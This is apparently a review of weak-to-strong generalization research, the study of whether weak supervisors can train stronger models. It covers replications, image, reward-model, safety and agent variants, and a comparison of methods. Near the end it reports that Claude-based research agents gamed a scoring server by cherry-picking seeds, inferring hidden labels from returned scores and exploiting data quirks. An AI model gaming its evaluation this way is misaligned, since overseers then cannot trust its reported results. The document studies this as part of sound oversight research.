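Some pairs of models show no effect. *EnsemW2S* (2024) tested Pythia, EleutherAI's family of small open models, on QuaRTz, a dataset of questions about how one quantity affects another. When the supervisor had 70 million or 160 million parameters, students trained in the ordinary way scored between 50.0% and 50.8%, about chance, even when the student had 2.8 billion parameters. With a supervisor of 410 million parameters, they scored between 55% and 58%. Yet EleutherAI, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters, found a positive PGR on 21 datasets,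 including QuaRTz. The most likely explanation is that the smallest Pythia models never learned the task, so their labels could not teach it to the student.

### The fixes on other models

The confidence loss gave the largest gain in OpenAI's paper, but it has not reproduced as reliably as the basic effect. In tests by Lang and colleagues, it beat naive fine-tuning in four of six cases and made no difference in one. In the sixth, with GPT-2 supervising on BoolQ, it left the student worse than its supervisor. The gap between supervisor and student there was one of the three widest they tested, although OpenAI had reported the biggest gains where the gap was widest. The student may have done worse because the loss strengthens whatever answers it already favours. If the weak labels are too poor to point the student to the right task, the loss makes it more confident in wrong answers.

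These numbers need some caution because Lang and colleagues ran the confidence loss as a baseline for their own method, which scored higher in every case. Someone trying to make the confidence loss work might have tuned it more carefully.

Different groups have also tested different versions of the loss. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) trained GPT-2 models on preference data about harmless responses and found that the loss helped only slightly. The researchers had set its weight to 0.2 because they used small batches and feared that the loss would make training unstable. At that weight, if the student's own answer is yes, the blended target is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the supervisor's probability of yes, which exceeds 0.5 only if that probability is above 0.375. The student can therefore overrule its supervisor only when the supervisor is nearly undecided,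 whereas at OpenAI's weight of 0.75 the student can always overrule it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* kept weights of 0.5 and 0.75 but tried phasing them in over 20%, 50% or all of the training data. A weak result with one of these versions is only limited evidence about the others.

Bootstrapping, which trains a chain of increasingly capable models, has had less testing on language tasks. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* reports putting GPT-3.5 Turbo between a weak model and GPT-4o-mini. The aim was for GPT-4o-mini to learn a style from the weak model without also learning its mistakes. The intermediate step protected GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to some extent, but the paper concludes that the weak model's errors still did too much damage. This fits the small gains OpenAI saw from bootstrapping on language tasks.

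## The same design in vision, reward models, safety tasks and agents

Most replications on open models kept OpenAI's kind of task, a text question with a known answer. They therefore don't resolve a concern that Burns and colleagues raised about their own results, which is called pretraining leakage. The student's pretraining data may have included similar questions, so the weak labels may only have to elicit something it has effectively seen before. Burns and colleagues suspect that an ability developed without such examples would be harder to elicit.

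Researchers have since applied the design to images, public preference data, harmful text and agents that act in simulated environments. Each version needs a new supervisor, student, label and ceiling, and some of these substitutions change what the experiment measures.

### Image models

Burns and colleagues were the first to apply the design to vision, in an appendix to their 2023 paper. The task was to classify photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 categories. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without category labels. The team froze both networks, trained a linear probe on each one's output using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, and tested it on another 10,000. For the ceiling, they trained a probe on the same network with correct labels.

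AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The stronger of the two DINO students reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. The other reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%.

Neither network had seen a category label in pretraining, and neither can be prompted for an answer, so two of the easy explanations for the language results don't apply. The evidence is still thin because it comes from one supervisor and two students. A linear probe also has much less capacity than a whole network to copy its supervisor's mistakes, but Burns and colleagues found that probes and full fine-tuning gave similar trends on the language datasets, which reduces that concern.

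*Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested many more pairs of image models. Its headline result, that a strong model supervised by a weak one can beat the same model trained on the whole labelled dataset, comes from runs in which the student saw the correct labels as well as the weak model's predictions. Those runs amount to ordinary knowledge distillation, which trains one network on another's outputs. Students that saw only the weak model's predictions always beat their teachers but never reached the ceiling.

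The most useful of these runs repeats the DINO result under harder conditions. A ResNet-50 network with 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet supervised a ViT-B network that had learned from the images without labels. The researchers fine-tuned the whole student, which gave it more room to copy its supervisor. The student reached 82.3% with plain distillation, compared with 83.5% for the same network trained on correct labels. Guo and colleagues don't report PGR, but their scores give a PGR of 62%.

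On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, plain distillation gives PGRs between 48% and 84% for five pairs of networks, with the lowest for the pair with the widest gap. The students seem to have started from random weights, as is usual in distillation. If so, they had no earlier knowledge for the weak labels to draw out, and a student can beat its teacher without any latent ability. A gain by itself is therefore poor evidence of elicitation. Guo and colleagues also don't mention splitting the standard 50,000 training images between teacher and student. If the teacher labelled images that it had trained on, its labels were better than its test score suggests, which explains part of the students' lead.

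OpenAI's auxiliary confidence loss carried over to images with mostly small gains. On weak predictions alone it beat plain distillation in six of seven comparisons, by between 0.06 and 1.2 points, and the largest gain again came where the gap was widest. Guo and colleagues proposed a version that sets the weight on the student's own answer separately for each image, and it scored another 0.1 to 0.4 points higher. It is hard to see why it should. The weight in their printed formula simplifies to

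β = p_w / (p_w + p_s)

where p_s is the probability that the student gives to its own first choice and p_w the probability that it gives to the teacher's. The weight is one half when the two agree and lower whenever they disagree. If the student is 90% sure of its own answer and gives the teacher's answer 5%, β is about 0.05, so the training target is almost entirely the teacher's. That is the reverse of what a loss meant to let a confident student overrule its teacher should do. Either the released code differs from the formula or the gain has another cause.

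### Reward models on public preference data

OpenAI's weakest result came on its private ChatGPT comparisons, where students recovered about a tenth of the gap. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained the same kind of reward model on six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The supervisor was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model or a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. For each dataset, the supervisor trained on the gold preference labels for half of the training data, then labelled the other half for the student. The ceiling was the student model trained on gold labels instead. In UltraFeedback, one of the helpfulness datasets, an AI model rather than people supplied the gold labels.

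The low PGR did not recur, but the new PGRs varied widely. Under naive fine-tuning, all six Llama students beat their supervisors by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points, with PGRs from 32% to 146%. Three of the six Qwen students did worse than their supervisors, and the other three beat theirs by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The Qwen PGRs ranged from −89% to about 1,000%.

The gains and PGRs together imply that the supervisor and the ceiling were never more than about 5.3 points apart, and that on one Qwen dataset they were less than 0.1 points apart. Because that gap was so small, a gain of 0.82 points gave a PGR of 1,000%. Le and colleagues warn readers about this and report the plain gains alongside the PGRs.

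The gaps may have been so small because of the choice of models. The Llama models had already been trained to follow instructions, a stage at which developers normally use human preferences, whereas OpenAI started from base models. The supervisor and student therefore probably both had some of the skill that the datasets test before the experiment began.

Five of the twelve naive students also scored above the ceiling, which shouldn't happen if gold labels are the best possible training signal. In preference data, a gold label is often the choice of one person or a few, and people disagree, so a supervisor's probabilities may be a smoother signal than the raw choices.

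On the chat preferences that Wen, Qiu and colleagues used, the best earlier method reached a PGR of only 0.23, which is nearer to OpenAI's result.

#### Testing on a different preference dataset

Le and colleagues also ran a test that OpenAI had not. They trained a student on one dataset and tested it on the other two datasets of the same kind, which had different prompts, responses and raters. They conclude that good results on the training dataset can hide failures on others.

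Their figures support a milder claim. Naive students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on an unfamiliar dataset, and their average lead there, 2.4 points, was twice the average on the dataset they had trained on. The students fell short of the ceiling by an average of 6.4 points on unfamiliar data, compared with 1.0 on familiar data, but Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those 6.4 points to the weak labels. A student trained on correct labels would also lose the remaining 5.2 points, because preferences learned from one dataset transfer imperfectly to another.

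The proposed remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal activity drifts from that of a frozen copy of itself made before training. It cut the 1.15 points to 0.23 and did best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But when Qwen models trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, the ANCHOR student remained 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

The confidence loss did better than naive fine-tuning on six of the twelve training datasets and worse on the other six. That agrees with OpenAI's finding that the loss doesn't help reward models.

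Neither study trained an assistant against one of these reward models. Le and colleagues came closer by using theirs to pick the best of four candidate responses, and ANCHOR improved the picks. Choosing among four responses is a much weaker test of a reward model than reinforcement learning, because an assistant in training can find responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

### Safety, toxicity and trust

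The original experiments gave little evidence on whether a weak supervisor can pass on behaviour that people care about for reasons other than accuracy. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) tested this with some of the smallest language models available. For safety and law, GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium.

Ye and colleagues' safety task was to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, a PGR of 18%. Sorting prompts into two classes is the same kind of task as those in OpenAI's language datasets, with different content, although Ye and colleagues present their work as a step from classification to practical alignment. In one of their printed examples, the student answered an unsafe prompt that both it and its supervisor had failed to identify.

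When the researchers trained several supervisors and let them vote on the labels, the supervisor's score rose to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754. PGR still fell to 17.4%, because the supervisor's score rose slightly more than the student's.

The toxicity task departs further from the original because its labels are text. The supervisor, fine-tuned on inoffensive text, wrote continuations of prompts, and the student trained on those. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of each model's own continuations, with lower scores better. The supervisor averaged 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling 0.200.

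The published PGR for toxicity is 0.373, but the formula in the same paper gives 0.037 / 0.059, or about 0.63. The published number is the share of the gap that remains, so the result is better than reported. It is also hard to interpret, because the table omits the student's score before training. Any model trained on inoffensive text is likely to become less toxic, so without that baseline we can't tell how much the supervisor contributed.

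In the legal task, the models judged whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. Ye and colleagues report that performance was noticeably better than the supervisor's but still below the ceiling.

#### Properties that a label can carry

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, asked whether a student inherits fairness, robustness and privacy from a supervisor that has them. They used the Pythia models and trained the supervisor with an extra term for each property:

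- **Fairness.** A penalty pushed the supervisor to give positive predictions equally often to people with and without a protected attribute, such as a given race or gender.
- **Robustness to attack.** The supervisor trained on deliberately altered examples as well as the originals.
- **Robustness to unfamiliar text.** The researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent each word.
- **Privacy.** The training procedure capped the influence of each example and added noise, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single example from the finished model.

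They then compared three arrangements, in which neither model, only the supervisor, or both models had the extra term. Fairness and the two kinds of robustness transferred markedly better when both models had it, but privacy showed no sign of transferring.

Only the middle arrangement isolates inheritance. When the student also trains with a fairness penalty, some of its fairness comes from the penalty rather than the supervisor. Someone overseeing a model more capable than themselves might still want to use such a penalty, but only for a property they can write down in advance and measure.

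The privacy result is expected, because privacy here concerns how much a model retains of its own training examples. A student fine-tuned in the ordinary way on fresh text can memorise that text regardless of who labelled it. Fairness can transfer because a fair supervisor produces a fair pattern of labels, which the student can learn. Weak labels can pass on only what shows up in them, a limit that OpenAI's accuracy scores could not have revealed.

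#### A supervisor that learns from its student

In all of these experiments the supervisor stays fixed while the student trains. In *MACPO* (2024), by contrast, weak teachers and strong students both train, in rounds, and each learns from good responses that the other wrote. The researchers also fine-tune copies of the models on bad behaviour to generate examples of responses to avoid. Each model learns to reject the bad responses from its own copy, because the researchers expect those to be the most familiar to it.

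This arrangement resembles one hoped-for form of human oversight, in which people become better supervisors by working with the model. It also makes PGR awkward to use, because the teacher's performance, which is the floor in PGR, changes every round. It adds a risk that doesn't arise with a fixed supervisor. If the student writes something wrong that looks good to the teacher, the teacher learns it too and will approve of it in the next round.

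### From single answers to sequences of actions

A weak label can be much longer than a yes or a no. In the mathematics experiments, for example, the supervisors wrote whole solutions. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* and used agents, which are models that take a series of actions, seeing the result of each before choosing the next.

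Their agents had to find and buy a product that fit a request in WebShop, carry out experiments in ScienceWorld, and do household tasks in AlfWorld, all of which are simulated environments. The supervisor, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, tried each task several times. Records of its actions, called trajectories, took the place of weak labels. The student was the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

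Attempts at the same task often begin alike and then part ways. Ye and colleagues merged them into a tree in which each branch is a different action, and used the tree in two ways:

- **Preferences at the branches.** Where two attempts diverged and one ended better, they trained the student to prefer the better continuation. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model.
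- **Search.** A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search walked down the tree many times, choosing branches that had led to high scores and sometimes branches that it had rarely tried. The student then imitated the best path.

| Average reward | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Student, preferences | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Student, search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
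| Strong model, expert demonstrations only | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

The ceiling model learned from expert demonstrations and then trained further to prefer them to its own attempts. The student trained by search came close to it in two environments and beat it in the third. (The running text of the paper puts the largest gain from the preference method over the supervisor at 4.3%, which doesn't match the 6 to 14 points in its table.)

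These gains are large, but the supervision was not weak in OpenAI's sense, because the environment, rather than the supervisor, scored every attempt, and did so correctly. The student therefore learned from mediocre attempts with reliable scores, which a person overseeing a more capable agent would not have. The student also seems to have started from the version already trained on expert demonstrations, whereas a student in OpenAI's design never sees gold labels. Ye and colleagues write that their student falls back to that version's performance when the weak attempts contain no useful information.

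The study does show that a weaker agent's failures can be useful training data, at least when something reliable marks them as failures. Using the tree helped. On AlfWorld, with Llama 3 8B as the student, expert demonstrations alone gave an average reward of 59.7. Preferences between random pairs of attempts raised it to 60.4, preferences at the branches to 61.9, and search to 65.7. A more capable supervisor also helped. On WebShop, the same student reached 60.8 from demonstrations alone, 63.7 with search through attempts from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 65.3 with search through attempts from the 13-billion-parameter version.

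One result is consistent with OpenAI's concern about students copying their supervisors. The DPO method includes a term that keeps the student close to the supervisor's behaviour. On ScienceWorld, strengthening that term cut the student's reward from 54.9 to 49.2, less than it earned when trained on expert demonstrations alone.

### Why these numbers cannot be ranked

The table below compares PGRs across domains for runs whose three scores are all public, though the comparison may not show where weak supervision works best. The PGRs for ImageNet with ViT-B, toxicity and WebShop are calculated from the published scores.

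| Experiment | Score | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, AlexNet to DINO ResNet-50 | Accuracy, 1,000 categories | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% |
| Burns and colleagues, AlexNet to DINO ViT-B/8 | Accuracy, 1,000 categories | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% |
| Guo and colleagues, ResNet-50 to ViT-B | Accuracy, 1,000 categories | 80.4 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 62% |
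| Ye and colleagues, unsafe prompts | Accuracy, 2 categories | 72.5 | 75.0 | 86.3 | 18% |
| Ye and colleagues, toxicity | Average toxicity, lower is better | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 63% |
| Ye and colleagues, WebShop with search | Average reward | 47.1 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 88% |

Each PGR is a share of a different gap, the one between the supervisor and that student's ceiling. The two DINO students had the same supervisor, images and test, but the one that gained more, 7.6 points against 4.1, had the lower PGR because its ceiling was higher. A researcher could therefore get a high PGR by picking a less capable student.

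The ceilings also come from different kinds of training. On WebShop, the ceiling could be either the model trained on expert demonstrations alone, which scores 51.0, or the model with extra preference training, which scores 58.3. The first is closer to OpenAI's ceiling, a strong model fine-tuned once on gold labels. The same student's PGR is 251% against the first ceiling and 88% against the second. On ImageNet, one study uses a probe as the ceiling and the other uses a fully fine-tuned network.

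Comparing raw gains instead of PGR doesn't solve the problem, because a point means something different on each scale. Random guessing scores 50% on balanced yes/no questions but only 0.1% on ImageNet. An average toxicity score has no natural unit, and the automatic tool that produces it makes errors. The gold labels in the preference datasets are disputed, so even a perfect judge of quality would not score 100%.

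Most of these studies also don't report how the strong model scores without weak labels. In the agent study, the strong model already led the supervisor by 12.4 points on ScienceWorld after training on demonstrations, before the weak attempts could contribute. The student's final lead was 17 points.

At most, the direction of the effect carries over across studies. Students beat their supervisors on images, on harmful text, in the simulated environments and, with Llama models, on all six preference datasets. The clearest exception is the Qwen reward models, which beat their supervisors on only half of the datasets.

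## Competing methods and what happened when they were tested again

Plain fine-tuning on weak labels usually leaves much of the gap to the ceiling, so most follow-up papers propose a way to close more of it, and nearly all of them report success. PGRs from different papers aren't comparable, so showing that a new method is better requires testing it against competing methods on the same models and data. Few methods have been tested this way.

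Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, sort the proposed methods into those that refine the student in repeated rounds and those that pool several weak supervisors. The methods also differ in where they get extra information. Some use more supervisors, some use arguments between models, and some use the strong student itself.

### Pooling weak supervisors

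Some methods combine several weak supervisors, since one may get a question right when another gets it wrong. The student trains on their majority vote or on an average of their probabilities. If three supervisors are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 78% of the time. With five, it is right about 84% of the time. *EnsemW2S* and *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* are both methods of this kind.

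In practice, small models that learned from similar text and then trained on the same task tend to fail on the same questions, so their mistakes are far from independent. When Ye, Xiao and Hui let several supervisors vote on which prompts were unsafe, accuracy rose only from 72.5% to 73.1%. Three supervisors with that accuracy and independent errors would have reached about 81%. Human overseers face the same limit, because if all the non-experts on a committee find the same false argument convincing, a vote will not correct the mistake.

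Pooling also raises the baseline from which PGR is measured, which is why PGR fell in that study even though the student improved. Comparisons between a pooled method and an ordinary one should use the student's raw score or measure PGR from the single supervisor's score for both.

### Letting models argue before the supervisor decides

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks a winner. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) added debate to the weak-to-strong design, using SciQ, a set of science questions. Two auxiliary Qwen-7B models took opposing positions on whether the proposed answer to each question was right. Over several rounds, each saw the other's explanation and revised its own. The weak model then read the two final explanations and decided whether the answer was right, and the strong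 student trained on those decisions.

Lang, Huang and Li, who had tested the confidence loss on Qwen-14B, tried a different version in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). They took arguments from a strong model that they assumed to be untrustworthy and gave them to the weak model as context during training. The hope is that a weak model can get reliable information from an unreliable strong one if a capable opponent contests each claim. The arguments were long, and an ensemble of weak models made better use of them. Lang and colleagues report that debate and the ensemble together improved results on OpenAI's language datasets, but we can't tell from this result how much debate contributed.

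Debate can improve the labels only if the correct side is more convincing to the judge and the debaters have information the judge lacks. But a debater that can answer the question correctly could have labelled it itself, so a fair test compares debate with the debater's own unaided answers as well as with plain weak labels. The debater's answers could be hard to beat on science questions of a kind that pretraining data probably contains.

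### Having the strong model rewrite the labels

Label refinement uses the strong model's knowledge before training begins. Researchers put some of the weak model's answers into the strong model's prompt as examples, ask it to answer each training question itself, and fine-tune it on the new answers. Alternatively, they show it one weak answer at a time and ask for a correction. Both versions use the weak answers to indicate what kind of response is wanted and rely on the strong model's ability to produce a good one.

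Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, asked whether this is the best anyone can do. They treat a language model as a mixture of "concepts", which are different ways of answering, such as a desirable and an undesirable persona. Aligning the model changes how often it uses each concept and leaves the concepts themselves alone. In this picture, the refined labels follow

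q_refined(y | x) = Σ_k p(y | x, k) · q̂(k | x)

Here p(y | x, k) is the probability that the strong model gives answer y to question x when using concept k, and q̂(k | x) is the weight it puts on concept k when given the weak examples. The refined labels are as good as gold labels only if those weights are exactly right.

Suppose we want a model that always uses the desirable persona, and the weak examples raise the strong model's use of it from 50% to 90%. A tenth of the refined labels will then come from the wrong persona, even if more questions are refined. Somerstep and colleagues call this error irreducible, and they prove that training directly on weak labels also has an irreducible error, because the student learns the supervisor's bias. Neither result rules out weak-to-strong generalization in OpenAI's sense, since a student can beat its supervisor by a wide margin and still never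 reach the ceiling, no matter how many weak labels it gets.

They also describe a procedure that does reach the target in theory. It identifies the concepts in the strong model's answers, finds which of them best match the weak labels, and takes the final answers from those. To test it, they taught GPT-4o-mini a persona using weak labels from four small open models. Direct training on the weak labels transferred the weak models' mistakes and made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely. The new procedure grouped GPT-4o-mini's answers into clusters and fine-tuned it only on the cluster closest to the weak labels. It did well on both accuracy and persona transfer.

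That experiment closely fits the theory because the researchers built it around two personas that the model could already adopt. They call it a toy setting and concede that the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, where they compared only the established approaches, refinement did better than training directly on weak models' answers but worse than training on a capable model's answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from the weak models' answers.

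### Passing on only what the weak model learned

A weak label carries the supervisor's limitations along with its lesson. Another family tries to separate the two by comparing a small model before and after its own training, and passing on only the difference:

reward(y) = log p_after(y) − log p_before(y)

The strong student writes an answer y, and the two terms are the probabilities the small model assigns to y after and before reinforcement learning. If training made the small model twice as likely to write y, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If it made y half as likely, the reward is −0.69. An answer too sophisticated for the small model to write gets a low probability both times, and the low values largely cancel.

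*Allspark* (2026) describes three recent methods of this kind. Direct-OPD uses the difference as a reward on the student's own answers. W2S-OPD adds a similar contrast to the strong model's own predictions and trains the student towards the sum. OPRD uses the weak model's change to rescale a training signal from a verifier, which checks whether each answer is right. With a reliable verifier, OPRD addresses an easier problem than OpenAI's, as the agent experiments did when the environment scored every attempt.

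### Which rivals each paper tested

The table shows what several studies compared their methods with. Critic training uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong student to write critiques that help its weak teacher judge.

| Study | What the method changes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* | The quality of both labels and questions | Naive fine-tuning |
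| Lang and colleagues, selective training | When to use the weak labels | Naive fine-tuning, confidence loss |
| Guo and colleagues | The weight on the student's own answer, image by image | Plain distillation, confidence loss |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Which of the strong model's own answers to train on | Direct weak training, label refinement |
| Le and colleagues | How far the student may drift from its pretrained self | Naive fine-tuning, confidence loss, SEAM |
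| Wen and colleagues | Anything the agents chose to try | Weak labels, confident weak labels, unsupervised elicitation, critic training, zero-shot prompting |

Newer methods are usually compared with naive fine-tuning, and often also with OpenAI's auxiliary confidence loss, which EleutherAI had not found convincingly better than naive fine-tuning with open models. These comparisons rarely test one newer method against another, and none includes pooling, debate and refinement together.

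SEAM is one of the few newer methods that a different group has rerun. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Li et al. (2025) had the strong model write a small decision tree of principles for each example. The weak model then picked the most informative parts of the tree and used them to label the example. Li et al. reported that this worked on six preference datasets.

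In a retest by Le and colleagues, a Llama student trained with SEAM on the HelpSteer3 dataset beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data and by 6.25 on UltraFeedback, neither of which it had trained on. On HelpSteer3 itself, it scored 15.67 points below its supervisor. A plausible explanation is that the strong model's principles describe helpfulness in general, so the labels lose whatever was specific to HelpSteer3's raters. If so, SEAM is poor at matching one group's preferences but may be good at learning broader ones. However, Le and colleagues were promoting a rival method, ANCHOR, and may not have implemented SEAM as well as possible.

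### Anthropic's retest of four earlier methods

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic published the most careful comparison on equal terms in April 2026, as part of their automated research project. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The team wanted a large gap between the two models, a supervisor that did better than chance, and models small enough to fine-tune in under two hours.

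All three tasks ask for a choice between two labels:

- **Chat preference:** which of two responses people preferred. The models trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the out-of-distribution test came from two other collections, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.
- **Mathematics:** whether a solution is correct. The training problems came from the DAPO-Math-17K collection and the out-of-distribution test from the American competition AIME.
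- **Code:** whether a program is correct. The models trained on easy to medium problems from a collection called TACO, and the out-of-distribution test used harder ones.

The team tried to remove shortcuts from the data. In the coding task, for instance, it balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so a model couldn't guess the label from how hard the problem looked.

Two of the researchers then spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: naive training on the weak labels, training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about, unsupervised elicitation, and critic training. They also prompted the strong model without training it, using a prompt Anthropic had highly optimised for its base models. The best of the four methods reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preference, and most baselines scored around 0.2 across the tasks.

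These scores are low for methods that had reportedly done much better elsewhere, but they come from one pair of small models. The retest also left out much of the literature. Critic training resembles debate because a strong model's arguments help a weak judge, but none of the four methods pools supervisors or has the strong model rewrite the labels from weak examples.

### How nine agents reached 0.97

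The team then gave the chat task to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's own model. Each agent had a separate workspace with tools for training models and the code for the baselines. They could post findings on a shared forum and exchange code. They received no correct labels for the training or test data. To check an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

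In five days and 800 combined hours, the agents raised the best performance gap recovered (PGR) on the chat test from 0.23 to 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

The team had given each agent a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. When nine agents started without separate directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas, mostly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, they still reached almost three times the human baseline. In earlier development runs, a fixed workflow made the agents do worse because it pushed them into full training runs before they had tested the assumption behind an idea.

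Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents outperformed human researchers, but the humans spent their week tuning four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also started from the humans' code and could request a score as often as they liked. The result still shows that a large, cheap search can find much better methods than a short manual effort, at least when one number measures success.

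One of the simpler methods the agents discovered, the "MDL curriculum", trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples the supervisor is most confident about, then for three gentler passes on all of them. It scored 0.68, while the human-tuned method, which also trains on confident weak labels, scored no higher than 0.23. The second stage may add a great deal, the human baseline may have had room to improve, or the agents' score may partly reflect tuning to the test.

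#### The posterior-label method, step by step

Wen and colleagues published outlines of five discovered methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not of the method that scored 0.97. The posterior-label method, with a PGR of 0.78, is the most instructive because the team later tried it on a commercial model. For each example, it calculates how much weight to give the supervisor's label and how much to give the student's prediction before training.

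The method starts by asking the strong base model which response in each pair is better, A or B. It uses three wordings of the question and shows the responses in both orders, because either can affect the model's choice. This gives six values of log p(A) − log p(B), called margins. Their average is the strong model's preference, and their spread indicates how stable that preference is.

Next it estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example. There are no correct labels, so the method fits two rates: how often the supervisor chooses A when A is better, and how often it chooses A when B is better. Both rates vary with the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, the spread of the margins, and whether the two models agree. The method picks the rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.

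Bayes' rule then combines the two sources:

P(A is better | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | A is better) × P(A is better)

The last term is the strong model's prediction. Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. Suppose also that, on examples like this one, the supervisor chooses B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The two products are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for A and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for B, so A's probability in the new label is 0.28 / 0.49, or about 57%. The label still favors A, but less strongly than the strong model did. If the supervisor were choosing at random, A's probability would stay at 70%.

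The student trains on these new labels. The method then uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability and recompute the labels. It runs this cycle twice and needs only the student at test time.

Like OpenAI's confidence loss, the method lets the student's predictions override its supervisor's labels, but it sets the balance between the two separately for each example. As in label refinement, it uses the strong model's prior knowledge to correct weak labels before training.

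### Whether the discoveries worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods discovered on chat data to mathematics and code, adjusting the settings for the new data but not the methods. The method with the highest PGR on chat transferred to both, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was about twice the best human-tuned one. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It depended heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

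On Claude Sonnet 4, the posterior-label method gained only half a point on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the margins, which were too weak to correct many labels. When the strong model doesn't clearly favor one answer, the method falls back on the supervisor's choice. In the example above, if the strong model had given A and B equal chances, the new label would have given A only 36%, and the student would have learned the supervisor's choice, B.

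The team asked the model only for a one-word choice between A and B. They suspect that letting the model reason first might have produced stronger margins, but they didn't try this.

Accounts of this test disagree about which method failed. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning one. The team's technical report identifies it as the posterior-label method, which scored 0.78. The Sonnet 4 result is evidence that one good method failed to transfer, but nobody has reported how the best method, which scored 0.97, does on a production model.

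### How the test set became a tuning set

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new data, because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server without limit. A test set measures performance on new data only if nobody has used the test scores to choose the method. Choosing by test score favours methods that were lucky on those particular questions as well as methods that are good, and the two can't be distinguished by score alone.

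Suppose 100 variants of a method all have a true PGR of 0.50, and chance typically moves each measured score by 0.05. The best of the 100 will score about 0.63, and the best of 1,000 would score about 0.66, although no variant is better than the others. The top score is inflated by luck, and the same variant will score about 0.50 on fresh data.

The agents that cherry-picked random seeds were exploiting this kind of luck. Others found patterns in the data that revealed the answer without the supervisor's help, worked out some of the hidden labels from the scores the server returned, or tested programs directly instead of judging them. Anthropic says it disqualified the hacks it detected. None of the researchers had predicted them.

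Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully, but the same hacks appeared.

The out-of-distribution questions couldn't reveal the problem either, because the server scored them as part of the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, the data researchers normally use for tuning. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited quirks of the data also did well on the out-of-distribution questions. The researchers therefore kept those tasks out of the main search and recommend checking any discovered method on entirely new datasets.

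By that standard, the better evidence for the agents' best method is its scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Both are somewhat inflated, since the team could adjust settings for each task. But luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97 that largely carries over to mathematics. The method seems to recover much more of the gap than the four older ones did, though the margin varies greatly between tasks.

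Human researchers can overfit a shared benchmark in the same way, but more slowly. Many weak-to-strong studies have reported results on SciQ and a few other datasets from OpenAI's released code. If each group tries several ideas and publishes the one that scored best, the published methods will have been selected for their scores on those datasets, even if each group was careful. Held-out datasets, such as those OpenAI set aside in 2023, protect against this only until other groups start tuning on them.

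### Reuse since April 2026

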